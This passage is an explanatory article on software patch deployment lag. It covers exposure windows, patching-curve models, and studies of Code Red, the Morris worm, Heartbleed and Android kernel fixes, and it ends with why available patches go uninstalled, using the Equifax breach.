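# Patch Deployment Lag and Worms That Spread Faster Than People Could Respond

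## From the discovery of a flaw to the last unpatched machine

Patch deployment lag is the time between a patch becoming available and someone installing it on a given machine. A patch is a change to released software that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not allow. When a vendor corrects its own copy of the code, its customers' copies stay the same until someone installs the patch on each machine. All the copies in use, whatever their version, make up the installed base.

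The people who run machines have many patches to install, and they often can't tell which few are urgent until attacks begin. A public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known vulnerability a number. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new entries between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers use very few of these vulnerabilities. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

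### One invented flaw, date by date

Suppose a company sells a file-sharing program that runs on 1,000 machines. The company releases the patch on day 0.

On day −1,100 the company ships a version in which a programmer forgot to check the length of incoming file names. An overlong name spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one makes the machine run the sender's commands. Nobody has noticed the flaw yet. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) proposed a life cycle for such flaws. They date a vulnerability's birth from deployment, so a bug that is never released doesn't count.

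On day −60 an outside researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. If a criminal had found it first, the date of discovery might never have become public. The vendor now has to fix the flaw, often by a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes the details. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that people can install the patch first.

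This vendor's engineers finish the patch on day −10 and test it until day 0. Meanwhile the flaw gets its CVE number. Organisations authorised to assign these numbers include software vendors, open-source projects and research groups, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

On day 0 the vendor releases the patch and a notice describing what it repairs. The moment the vulnerability becomes public in this way is called disclosure. The first machine checks for updates automatically and installs the patch within the hour, so its deployment lag is close to zero.

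On day 10, an attacker who has compared the unpatched program with the patched one finishes an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. The attacker tries it on a stranger's machine the same day, so the time to exploit is ten days. Some sources count from disclosure and others from the patch's release, but here both happened on day 0. If exploitation begins before the event a source counts from, the time to exploit is negative.

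CISA can now add the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy. CISA accepts a failed attack on a decoy machine as evidence, but not a researcher's published demonstration. Since June 2026, a CISA directive has made listing one of the factors that determine how urgently US federal agencies must patch (CISA, 2026).

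The median machine, the 500th of the 1,000, gets the patch on day 20, and the last one gets it on day 365. A machine's exposure window is the time during which it is vulnerable and an exploit exists. The first machine has no exposure window, the median machine's lasts ten days, and the last machine's lasts 355.

### When the dates come in another order

Real flaws are less orderly than this example. If attackers had found this one on day −200 and used it quietly, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone exploits before a patch exists. After day 0 it is an n-day. Other definitions of "zero-day" differ. Greig reserves the term for exploitation before the vendor knows of the flaw, while *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) uses it for exploitation before public disclosure. An attack on day −30, when the vendor knows of the flaw and is still writing the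 patch, is a zero-day only by the second definition. For anyone studying patches, the natural dividing line is whether a patch exists, because that determines whether the victim could have installed one.

Attackers can exploit a flaw for months before it becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras searched download records from 11 million machines running Symantec's security software for malicious files that were circulating before the flaws they used were disclosed. They found 18 vulnerabilities that had been exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and most hit fewer than 1,000 of the machines in the data. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to five orders of magnitude.

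A patch can also come out long before anyone explains what it is for. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, examined 94 vulnerabilities whose first traces on the code-hosting site GitHub predated their entry in the US national vulnerability database by a year or more. The median time to patch was 9 days and the median time to public disclosure was 619. The study selected these cases for their slow disclosure, and they made up about 15% of the vulnerabilities for which the team had usable dates, so the medians don't describe ordinary flaws. In cases like these, an operator can have a security fix available for a year and a half with no particular reason to hurry to install it. In six of the 94 cases, the public learned of the flaw before any patch existed, by about four months on average.

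### Who has to act, and who calls it fixed

A patch usually passes through several parties. The vendor writes it. A distributor or device maker that ships the vendor's code in its own product then has to add the patch, test the result and release its own update. The operator, whoever runs the machine, decides when to install it, and a user may still have to accept the update or restart the machine. On a home computer, the operator and the user are the same person.

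Willis (2025), announcing a change in Project Zero's disclosure policy, distinguishes two delays. The "patch gap" is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. The "upstream patch gap" is an earlier delay, between the original vendor having a fix and the companies that build on its code putting it into their products. This earlier delay is long for chips and the software that drives them, which Project Zero had been working on. To shorten it, Project Zero has been testing a new policy since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires, without technical details, so that companies downstream know a patch is coming.

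Suppose 150 of the 1,000 machines are storage boxes from another manufacturer that include the file-sharing program. The program's original vendor releases its patch and closes the case on day 0. The manufacturer releases its own update on day 95, and the owners install it on day 100. The manufacturer could report a deployment lag of five days. Measured from the original vendor's release, the lag is 100 days, and the exploit has existed for 90 of them. Both figures are correct, but only the longer one shows how long the owners' machines stayed vulnerable after the original patch came out.

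Arbaugh and colleagues describe the states of a machine rather than those of a flaw. A machine is hardened when it has every security patch, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised once someone has broken in. It moves between the first two states throughout its life, because each new patch makes the machine vulnerable, by this definition, until someone installs the patch. They add that in practice administrators never patch every machine at risk, and a vulnerability dies out as people retire old machines and attackers lose interest.

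### A sum in machine-days

Exposure across a whole installed base can be added up. If machine $i$ gets the patch on day $d_i$ and the exploit appears on day 10, the machine is exposed for $\max(0, d_i - 10)$ days. Adding this over all the machines gives the total in machine-days. An invented schedule for the 1,000 machines:

| Machines | Patch installed | Days exposed, each | Machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
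| 400 that update automatically | by day 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 whose operators test first | day 20 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 200 that wait for scheduled maintenance | day 40 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 150 storage boxes | day 100 | 90 | 13,500 |
| 50 that everyone forgot | day 365 | 355 | 17,750 |
| Total: 1,000 | | | 39,250 |

The forgotten 5% of machines account for 45% of the exposure, yet the median patch time would still be 20 days if those 50 machines never got the patch. If the attacker worked twice as fast and finished on day 5, 600 machines would each gain five days of exposure, raising the total by 3,000 machine-days, or about 8%. Finding the forgotten machines and patching them on day 100 would cut the total by 13,250 machine-days, or about a third. These proportions depend on the patching schedule, and the attacker's speed would matter far more if every machine had the patch by day 12, but a long tail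 of late machines tends to dominate total exposure.

The measure is crude because it weights a payroll server the same as a lobby screen. It also ends when a machine is patched, but a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. For that reason, CISA tells federal agencies in certain cases to check whether someone broke in before the patch was installed.

### Two races

Machine-days are a suitable measure when an attacker works through victims over weeks. Operators race to install patches while attackers write exploits and look for targets, and both sides take days or months. Arbaugh and colleagues traced three such races in the records of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of intrusions. One involved phf, a small directory-lookup program that came with popular web servers. Jennifer Myers disclosed its flaw in February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed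 within weeks. Someone released an automated exploit in June. Reported break-ins rose steeply in August and continued until November 1998. In all three cases, a patch was available at least a month before victims reported intrusions, and the large increase in intrusions followed the automated exploit more closely than the disclosure.

The data include only incidents that victims chose to report, a limitation noted in the study. The three flaws were also the ones with the most incidents on file, so they can't be taken as typical of vulnerabilities in general. But under-reporting probably can't explain two years of reported break-ins through a flaw that had a published fix. Later sections cover measurements of how fast operators patch and how fast attackers write exploits today.

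Once an outbreak begins, the attack spreads by itself, and a defence has minutes or hours to stop it. Success depends on reaction time, which runs from the first infection until a defence is active and includes detecting the attack and notifying everyone who must respond. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, sort the possible defences into prevention, which leaves fewer machines vulnerable beforehand; treatment, which patches and disinfects machines during the outbreak; and containment, which blocks traffic between infected machines and the rest. They expected little from treatment in the short term because people need days to design, write and test a patch, and Code Red, the 2001 outbreak they studied, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours.

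When a patch is ready before an attack begins, the only remaining delay is installing it. Suppose a self-spreading attack on the file-sharing flaw starts on day 50. The 800 machines that already have the patch are safe. The owners of the 150 storage boxes have nothing to install yet, because the manufacturer's update is still 45 days away. The patch for the 50 forgotten machines has been available for seven weeks, but it helps only if their operators can hear about the attack, find the machines and install the patch before the attack reaches them. If the attack reaches them in ten minutes, they can't. Patched machines give the others some indirect help by lowering the contact rate, which is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time early in an outbreak. For an attack that picks addresses at random, patching 800 machines out of 1,000 cuts that rate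 to a fifth. This slows the spread but doesn't protect any particular unpatched machine.

### Worms, and the night of 2 November 1988

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, recommends using "virus" for code that attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), which featured "tapeworms" that lived in computers and spread between them. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto borrowed the name for programs they built in the late 1970s, which were benign and did maintenance on the laboratory's machines.

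Robert T. Morris wrote the first worm to cause widespread trouble. It started running at about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 November 1988, when the internet had roughly 60,000 machines. The worm got in through flaws in two standard Unix programs: sendmail, which delivers mail, and fingerd, which answers queries about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited trusted logins between machines, and patching the two programs would not have removed those weaknesses. It reinfected the same machines repeatedly until many could do nothing else. Spafford cites estimates that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10% of the internet.

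No patch was ready, so defenders quickly wrote one during the outbreak. Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a warning and a sendmail patch at 5:54 the next morning, about thirteen hours after the worm's first run. The patch was slow to reach some sites because it had to travel over the network under attack, and some sites had disconnected to protect themselves. Spafford, at Purdue University, couldn't read the warning at 7:30 because the machines there were overloaded. He forwarded it at 8:18, and that message reached the University of Maryland at nine in the evening. A Harvard acquaintance of Morris had posted an anonymous tip in the middle of the night on how to stop the worm, but it took well over 24 hours to get through.

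The first patch was also incomplete. By mid-afternoon, Purdue staff were finding machines with the repaired sendmail infected again, because the worm could still use its other routes. Bostic's patches for both programs went out at 7:19 that evening but arrived corrupted, and many sites had to wait until the following day. The worm began attacking machines at the University of Pennsylvania at about eleven on the first night and made 210 attempts over the next twelve hours. All of them failed because none of the machines was susceptible.

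## How quickly patches spread through machines in use

A patching curve shows the share of machines still vulnerable at each moment after a patch comes out. It starts near 100% and falls as people install the patch. The height of the curve on day 30 is the chance that an affected machine an attacker picks at random that day is unpatched.

The simplest model assumes that a share $R$ of the machines never gets the patch. The others get it at a constant rate $k$, so that each day the same fraction of those still waiting drops out:

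$$U(t) = R + (1 - R)\,e^{-kt}$$

Here $U(t)$ is the share of machines still vulnerable after $t$ days. The half-life, $\ln 2 / k$, is the time it takes for half of the machines still due for the patch to get it. If every machine eventually gets the patch, $R$ is zero and the half-life equals the median time to patch.

In October 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's put the median time to patch a known exploited vulnerability at 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). With $R$ at zero, that gives a $k$ of about 0.008 per day, which implies that about 95% of cases are still open after 7 days, 89% after 14 days, and 5% after a year.

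The median alone gives little information about the end of the curve. If a fifth of the cases never close, the rest must have a half-life of about 61 days to keep the median at 87 days. After two weeks, 88% of cases are still open, too close to the 89% above to tell apart. After a year, 21% are still open instead of 5%. If half the machines or more never get the patch, there is no median, because the curve never falls to 50%.

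### Machines that never get the patch

In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) tracked the spread of one patch across 891 web servers. On 30 July 2002, the OpenSSL project, whose free software encrypts web connections, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server, and released the patch the same morning. An advance warning allowed Rescorla to start measuring that day. To find servers, Rescorla searched Google for "https" with each of 10,000 random dictionary words, and kept the servers that advertised OpenSSL.

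The patches did not change the software's version number, so checking it would not have shown which servers were patched. Instead, twice a day, Rescorla sent each server a message that was one byte too long. Patched servers rejected the message, while unpatched servers accepted it without harm because the extra byte landed where it did no damage.

Administrators fixed 16% of the servers within a day, but after two weeks they had fixed less than a third. The curve that Rescorla fitted to the first four weeks, in per cent, was $36e^{-0.11t} + 60$. A rate of 0.11 per day is a half-life of about six days, so the people who patched were quick. The other 60% of servers stayed vulnerable. (The fitted curve starts at 96 instead of 100. So many administrators patched on the first day that a constant rate doesn't fit them.)

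Rescorla had expected these administrators to do better than average. They had chosen to run security software, and the main free operating systems offered an update within about two days. The stragglers included servers at universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, so these weren't abandoned machines. Administrators could also have closed the hole by changing one line in a configuration file, but no more than ten servers appeared to have this change at any time.

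Administrators were more likely to patch servers that were already up to date. They fixed about 70% of the servers that were already running the latest version, 30 to 40% of those a few releases behind, and none of the oldest. The machines that make up $R$ therefore tend to be ones that missed earlier patches too, and an attacker who finds one may have several flaws to choose from.

The first fix had made it easy to crash a server remotely, so the OpenSSL team released a corrected version on 9 August. Uptake of this version was lower than for the first fix, with fewer than 5% of the servers running it on day 27. Rescorla advised vendors to put everything into the first release, because users are reluctant to install a second.

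### A second wave when the worm arrives

The model also assumes that the patching rate stays the same, and attacks change it. On 13 September 2002 a worm called Slapper began using the OpenSSL flaw, when almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. A new round of patching followed, and the curve headed for a floor of about a third. (The rate printed for this second wave, 0.008 per day, is probably a misprint for 0.08. It would mean a half-life of 87 days, whereas Rescorla reports that nearly everyone who patched in either wave had done so within three weeks.)

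Rescorla inferred that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until an exploit is circulating, and those who do nothing. Waiting can be a deliberate policy, since a patch may itself be faulty. But Rescorla based this grouping on one flaw in one program, and says that confirming it would require comparing many packages.

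A year earlier, the Code Red worm had produced the same two-step pattern. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and its main outbreak began on 19 July 2001, more than three weeks after a patch came out. For *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown picked 10,000 of the infected addresses at random every day from 24 July to 28 August and probed them to see whether each machine had the patch.

The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and resume on the 1st, so everyone knew the deadline for patching, and the press covered it heavily. Yet the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. After the worm started spreading again on 1 August, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

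By 14 August owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea, 15% in Taiwan and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues attributed the gap to language and called for better warnings in countries where people don't speak English. Their table fits that explanation only loosely, since English-speaking Australia (37%) had a lower patched share than Germany (56%), the Netherlands (46%) and Japan (39%). Differences in who ran the machines could explain as much of the gap. In the .edu domain, used mostly by American universities, the patched share was 81%.

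Every machine in the survey had caught the worm, so these percentages leave out anyone who patched in the weeks before 19 July and cover only the slower part of the installed base. The 64% is also a share of only the machines that answered. At one German dial-up provider, 81% of probes timed out and another 16% were refused. When an address did not answer, its machine might have been switched off or put behind a filter, or the provider might have given the address to another customer.

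Reassigned addresses also make it hard to count machines. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many home and office machines got a new address each time they connected, and each address was counted as a separate machine. Machines that share one address are undercounted.

### When a few operators hold most of the machines

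One company may run a large part of the installed base, so the share of machines still vulnerable can drop in steps rather than along the smooth curve expected if thousands of people decided separately. Two of the three big falls in Rescorla's data came from two hosting providers, SecureSites and Verio, each patching its customers' servers within a day or so. On day 27, 15% of the Verio servers were still vulnerable, compared with 71% of servers whose network operator had at most four in the sample.

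The same thing happened on a larger scale with Heartbleed, another flaw in OpenSSL. It let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords and the server's private encryption key. The OpenSSL project disclosed it on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a fresh 1% sample of the internet. In one 24-hour period on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all servers offering encrypted web connections (HTTPS) fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a handful of hosting companies patched their servers. In the first scan, ten networks had accounted for more than half of the vulnerable servers but under 9% of all HTTPS servers.

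With ownership this uneven, the median patching time per organisation can differ greatly from the median per machine. If nine small firms with ten machines each patch on day 10, and one large firm with 910 machines patches on day 100, the median is 10 days across organisations but 100 days across machines. The median per machine is the right one for estimating a worm's spread, because worms infect individual machines, though a report on corporate diligence might reasonably use the median per organisation.

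A much smaller share of machines also stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed than to the flaw of 2002. Among popular sites with encrypted connections, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% two days after disclosure to 3.1% on 4 June, with most of the fall in the first two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24 to 55% of these sites were vulnerable at the outset, so between half and four-fifths of the affected sites had patched before the first scan. Only 6 to 13% of the affected sites were still vulnerable in June. The scanner recorded tests that timed out as safe and so missed about 6 to 11% of vulnerable machines, which means the true vulnerable shares were slightly higher.

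Popular websites have more staff than the average server, and the press gave Heartbleed extraordinary attention. These factors may explain the faster patching, though administrators may also have learned something in twelve years.

In late April the team found 588,686 machines across the internet that were still vulnerable. Of these, 56% were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and storage boxes, which their administrators probably couldn't patch yet. The team excluded these devices and emailed 2,308 randomly chosen network operators, then waited nine days before emailing a similar group. After eight days, 39.5% of the operators who had received the email had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the others.

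The experiment counted an operator as having begun patching once it had patched one machine, so it doesn't measure how many machines the emails fixed. But it suggests that some of the floor consists of machines that operators were willing to patch but had lost track of. Seventeen of the operators answered a survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. When asked why they still had vulnerable machines, most said that they didn't control those servers directly or that their own scans must have missed them.

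### Patched servers with exposed keys

To recover fully from Heartbleed, a website had to install the patch, generate a new private key, get a new certificate for it and have the old certificate revoked. A site proves its identity with a certificate tied to a private key that only the site should hold, so anyone who had copied the key from the server's memory before the patch could go on impersonating the site afterwards.

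Durumeric and colleagues tracked popular sites that were vulnerable to Heartbleed on 9 April 2014. Within a month, about 73% had patched, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% reused the old key, which gained them nothing, and just 19% revoked the old certificate. So at least six in seven of the patched sites kept a certificate whose key might have leaked, though they all appear as fixed on the patching curve.

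The extent of the harm is unknown. An old key was dangerous only if somebody had taken it, and traffic recorded at four sites before the disclosure showed no sign of anyone using the flaw. The first attempts came less than a day after the disclosure. Sites that were still open on 9 April had therefore been exposed for at least a day while people were trying the exploit, so their owners had little reason to assume the key was safe.

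### Forgotten copies on ordinary computers

Researchers can scan servers from outside to see whether they are patched, but programs such as word processors and PDF readers don't respond to these scans. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied such programs using five years of records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the security firm Symantec. The records show which program files each machine downloaded, from which the team worked out when it moved from a vulnerable version to a patched one. They covered 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs, putting those fixed by the same updates together to form 408 groups.

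Many machines leave such a dataset before they get the patch, for instance because the owner uninstalls Symantec's software. The standard way of handling this comes from medical statistics, where patients drop out of trials. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies together the shares that "survive" each day on which something happens:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

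On day $t_i$, $n_i$ machines are vulnerable and still under observation, and $d_i$ of them get the patch. The estimated share still vulnerable is the product of $1 - d_i/n_i$ over all such days. Suppose 20 of 100 vulnerable machines get the patch on day 10, and 40 of the remaining 80 then vanish from the data. On day 30, 10 of the last 40 get the patch. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60% still vulnerable. Counting the vanished machines as unpatched would give 70%, counting them as patched would give 30%, and deleting their records would give 50%. The estimate is reliable only if the vanished machines were patched at about the same rate as those that stayed. Some machines vanish because their owners drop their security software, and those owners may well be worse at patching, in which case the true share still vulnerable is higher.

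The results can be used to test whether the patching rate is constant. If it is, and $R$ is zero, 90% of machines should be patched after about 3.3$h$ days, where $h$ is the number of days it takes to patch half of them. The third column below shows that prediction, and the others are medians from Nappa and colleagues.

| Program | Days until half patched | Predicted days until 90% patched | Observed days until 90% patched | Share of update groups that got to 90% |
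|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 50 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 120 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 262 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | 123 | 409 | 651 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 625 | 219 | 13% |

Chrome, which updated itself automatically throughout, took about five times as long as predicted to reach 90% patched. Only 13% of Adobe Reader's update groups reached 90%, and because the average covers only these faster groups, it makes Reader appear to have been patched sooner than predicted. No group of flaws in Wireshark, a network analysis tool that users had to update by hand, reached 50% by the end of the study.

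Earlier research had found 97% of Chrome copies up to date within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the earlier work counting copies in active use, while theirs included copies that people had installed but rarely opened. A browser that nobody opens is hard to attack through a malicious web page, though an attacker can sometimes get another program to open it. The Symantec data overstate how many machines are vulnerable, because they don't record when somebody removes a program, so a machine without it still counts as vulnerable.

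Patching one program can leave a machine vulnerable if another program contains the same flawed code. Adobe's library for playing Flash files came with the browser plugin and also inside Adobe Reader. Someone with the newest plugin but an old Reader could still be attacked through a PDF with a Flash exploit embedded in it. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two of the programs they studied. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart and up to 118 days apart, and many people then installed one without the other. A fixed machine could also become vulnerable again if its owner installed a printer driver that came with an old copy of Reader.

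Vendors were not the main source of delay in these data. For 77% of the vulnerabilities, the first patched copies turned up within a week before or after disclosure. Yet when an exploit appeared, the median share of vulnerable machines that already had the patch was at most 14%. This figure is an upper limit because the team dated exploits from public databases and antivirus records, which tend to lag behind the first attacks. It covers only the small share of the 1,593 vulnerabilities that had a recorded exploit.

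### Medians from 2025 and 2026

Moody's October 2026 report gives 87 days for known exploited vulnerabilities and 107 for flaws with no known exploitation. On the simple model, 89% of the first kind and 91% of the second would be open after two weeks, so knowing that criminals are using a flaw appears to speed up patching only slightly. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* gives an earlier Moody's figure of 59 days for flaws used to launch ransomware, among the organisations Moody's rates. At that rate, 85% would still be open after two weeks.

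The underlying data come from Bitsight, a firm that assesses organisations' security from outside. They date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years. As Poireault notes, Moody's itself warns that remediation times may have changed since. The data also cover only the first few weeks after disclosure for flaws disclosed in January 2026, so they miss any slower fixes. Unless the analysts accounted for flaws that were still unfixed, as the Kaplan-Meier method does, the medians are too low.

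Patching still varies by region, as it did between countries in 2001. According to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*, Moody's found that North American and European firms generally patch better than firms in emerging markets. It also found that health care, education and public finance tend to patch more slowly than technology and telecommunications. Universities, which performed best after Code Red, are now in one of the slower sectors.

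Verizon's 2026 breach report shows much faster patching than an 87-day median would imply, though patching slowed between 2024 and 2025. The report uses more than a billion records from the security firm Qualys, whose customers scan their own machines for flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of instances were still open in 2025 four weeks after CISA put a flaw on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed open for the long term. In the model, these figures give a half-life of a little over two weeks for the flaws that people do fix. With an 87-day median, 80% would still be open after four weeks.

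Both can be right, because they measure from different starting points and cover different machines. Moody's counts from disclosure. Verizon's curve starts when CISA lists the flaw, which can be much later, and customers had already fixed 12% of the instances by then. Organisations that pay for a scanning service probably patch faster than those that don't, and the records omit any machine that nobody has added to the scanner. Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from when Qualys detects the flaw on a machine to when somebody closes it. A median of closure times can include only closed flaws, so it leaves out the 9% in the tail.

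The measured lag can depend entirely on the starting date. If lag is counted from disclosure, an operator who patched one of the slowly disclosed flaws in Sridharkumar and colleagues' study on the day the flaw became public would have a lag of zero, however long the patch had been available.

Qualys customers closed more instances of listed flaws within four weeks of listing in 2025 than in 2024, but the total grew faster. It rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Multiplying each year's total by the share closed within four weeks gives about 215 million closed in 2024 and 340 million in 2025, an increase of more than half. Part of the growth in the total may only reflect Qualys scanning more machines, which Abbasi doesn't separate out.

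Abbasi concludes that more spending on staff or tools can't close the gap, and cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching that depends on human approval. Qualys sells the automated alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion also goes too far. Customers with the same kind of processes got to 27% in 2024, so 35% can't be the limit.

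### Linux fixes on their way to phones

All of the figures so far are for patches that operators could have installed. For Android phones, much of the delay comes before a patch is available to install. Android's core is a version of the Linux kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. A fix by the Linux developers has to go into Linux's long-term versions, then into the kernel branches that Google maintains for Android, and then into the firmware for each phone model.

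Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, traced this route for 17 Linux vulnerabilities that they had shown to be exploitable from an ordinary Android app. For the last step, they looked at two Google phones, the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, and counted each combination of a flaw and a phone as one pair. In eight pairs, the fix arrived during the study, a median of 181 days after it appeared in Linux. The fastest took more than 60 days. The median was 149.5 days when counted from the flaw's public CVE entry.

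The number is based on only eight pairs, and both phones come from the company that maintains Android, so it can't represent Android phones in general. It also leaves out nine pairs in which the fix had not arrived by the end of the study, after a median wait of 154 days. Because those nine are more than half of the 17 pairs, the median for all 17 can't yet be known.

Leaving out unpatched cases also makes a big difference one step earlier, where the sample is larger. In 201 cases in which a fix reached one of Google's Android kernel branches, the fix took a median of 21.5 days to arrive. When Shehada and Qian added 196 cases in which the branch was still unpatched, or had been when Google stopped supporting it, the median rose to at least 71.4 days.

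A phone can receive every update on time and still miss a fix. For one flaw, a repaired kernel branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older branch until at least 15 September. It received three firmware releases in that time, two of which updated the kernel without including the fix, so the phone would have looked fully up to date to its owner. The 181-day measurement ends when Google released the repaired firmware and excludes any further time owners took to install it.

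## Why available patches go uninstalled, and the 2017 Equifax breach

An external scan can show that a machine lacks a patch, but rarely why. To protect a machine, an operator has to know what software is on it, learn that a patch exists, decide how urgent the patch is, test it, schedule and install it, restart the program, and check that the patch took effect. If any of these steps fails, the machine can stay vulnerable.

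Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019), in *Keepers of the Machines*, surveyed 102 system administrators about patching and interviewed 17. The administrators went through much the same stages as people updating their own computers, but for many machines at once. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, examined 132 late patching tasks over four years at two healthcare organisations. The most common cause of delay was difficulty coordinating people, and most delays arose during deployment, after planning and testing. Because the study covered only late tasks, it doesn't measure how often patching runs late.

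The case with the fullest public record is the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, in which attackers stole data on more than 145 million people. The attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* compares the company with its two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, which learned of the flaw in the same week.

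### From inventory to verification

An operator needs an inventory of its machines and the software on each. Inventories go out of date as staff add machines, and a former Equifax vice-president told the Subcommittee that Equifax's inventory may have lagged because the company kept buying other firms. A component such as Struts is especially easy to miss because programmers build it into their own applications, so it may not show up in a list of installed programs. TransUnion's inventory also recorded who owned each system, so its security staff knew whom to call.

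News of a patch then has to reach someone who can act on it. Li and colleagues found that administrators learned of patches from many scattered sources. A large organisation usually has a central team that collects warnings and forwards them, which works only if its mailing list includes the people who run the affected software. But if the list is long, most recipients get used to warnings that don't concern them.

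Organizations must next rank the flaws. They usually start with a severity score of up to 10, but too many flaws score near the top. In 2017 the US national vulnerability database rated 2,165 flaws at 9 or above, about 15% of the total and nearly six a day. Staff of Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, told the Subcommittee, "If everything is critical then nothing is critical." The score also doesn't reflect which machine has the flaw. A flaw that scores 7 on a public server full of personal data may deserve attention before one that scores 9 on an isolated test machine.

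Operators test patches because a change in one program can break another that depended on the old behaviour. To patch a component like Struts, programmers may have to rebuild the application with the new version and test all of it. A later section compares the risk of skipping the test with the risk of waiting.

Installation often interrupts a service, so someone has to agree to a time. At Equifax, the business unit manager, the system owner and the application owner each had a role in patching, and the company installed most patches during scheduled maintenance. If maintenance is monthly and patches come out at random times, a patch waits about 15 days on average for the next session. If the operator misses that session because a test is unfinished or a manager is away, the patch waits another month.

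A federal official told the Subcommittee that Struts can be hard to patch because much of the work is manual, while Mandiant said this patch was easy to deploy on a default installation. Both can be right, because many companies had built Struts into their own software.

After a patch is installed, a running program keeps the old code in memory until someone restarts it. If an administrator replaces a faulty library on a server's disk but doesn't restart the programs that use it, the server is as vulnerable as before, though a tool that reads version numbers from the disk reports it as patched. Restarts interrupt users, so people put them off.

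Finally, someone has to verify the result. A scan that finds no flaw may mean that the patch worked, the software was never there, or the scanner checked the wrong place. TransUnion rescanned its whole network every week and tracked each problem until someone closed it.

### Software that its operator can't patch

Some operators do everything within their control and still have no patch to install. TransUnion patched some copies of Struts within days of the announcement in March 2017, but it didn't deal with the last ones until August 2018. Some were embedded in other companies' products, and those companies had to produce the patches. Others needed long testing or consultation with customers.

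Unsupported software may never get a patch. An Equifax employee in Spain replied to the company's warning about Struts that his office used two versions not listed as affected. The security team confirmed this, but added that Apache no longer supported either version and that both had other unfixed vulnerabilities that were several years old. The safe course is then to move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting the application. An Equifax document from August 2017 described the company's global patching as at risk because staff couldn't fix the problems without moving old applications to current software. It said this move would itself bring "significant operational risk".

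Hospitals and factories have a similar problem with machines that a manufacturer has certified in only one configuration. A hospital scanner may run an ordinary version of Windows, but the hospital usually can't install Microsoft's patch until the scanner's manufacturer has tested it. The US Food and Drug Administration said in 2016 guidance that manufacturers don't generally need its advance approval for routine security patches, though people often blame regulators for the delay.

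An operator in any of these positions can disconnect the machine, put a filter in front of it or accept the risk. Disconnecting or filtering can be done within hours, though neither removes the flaw.

### When patches arrive faster than people can install them

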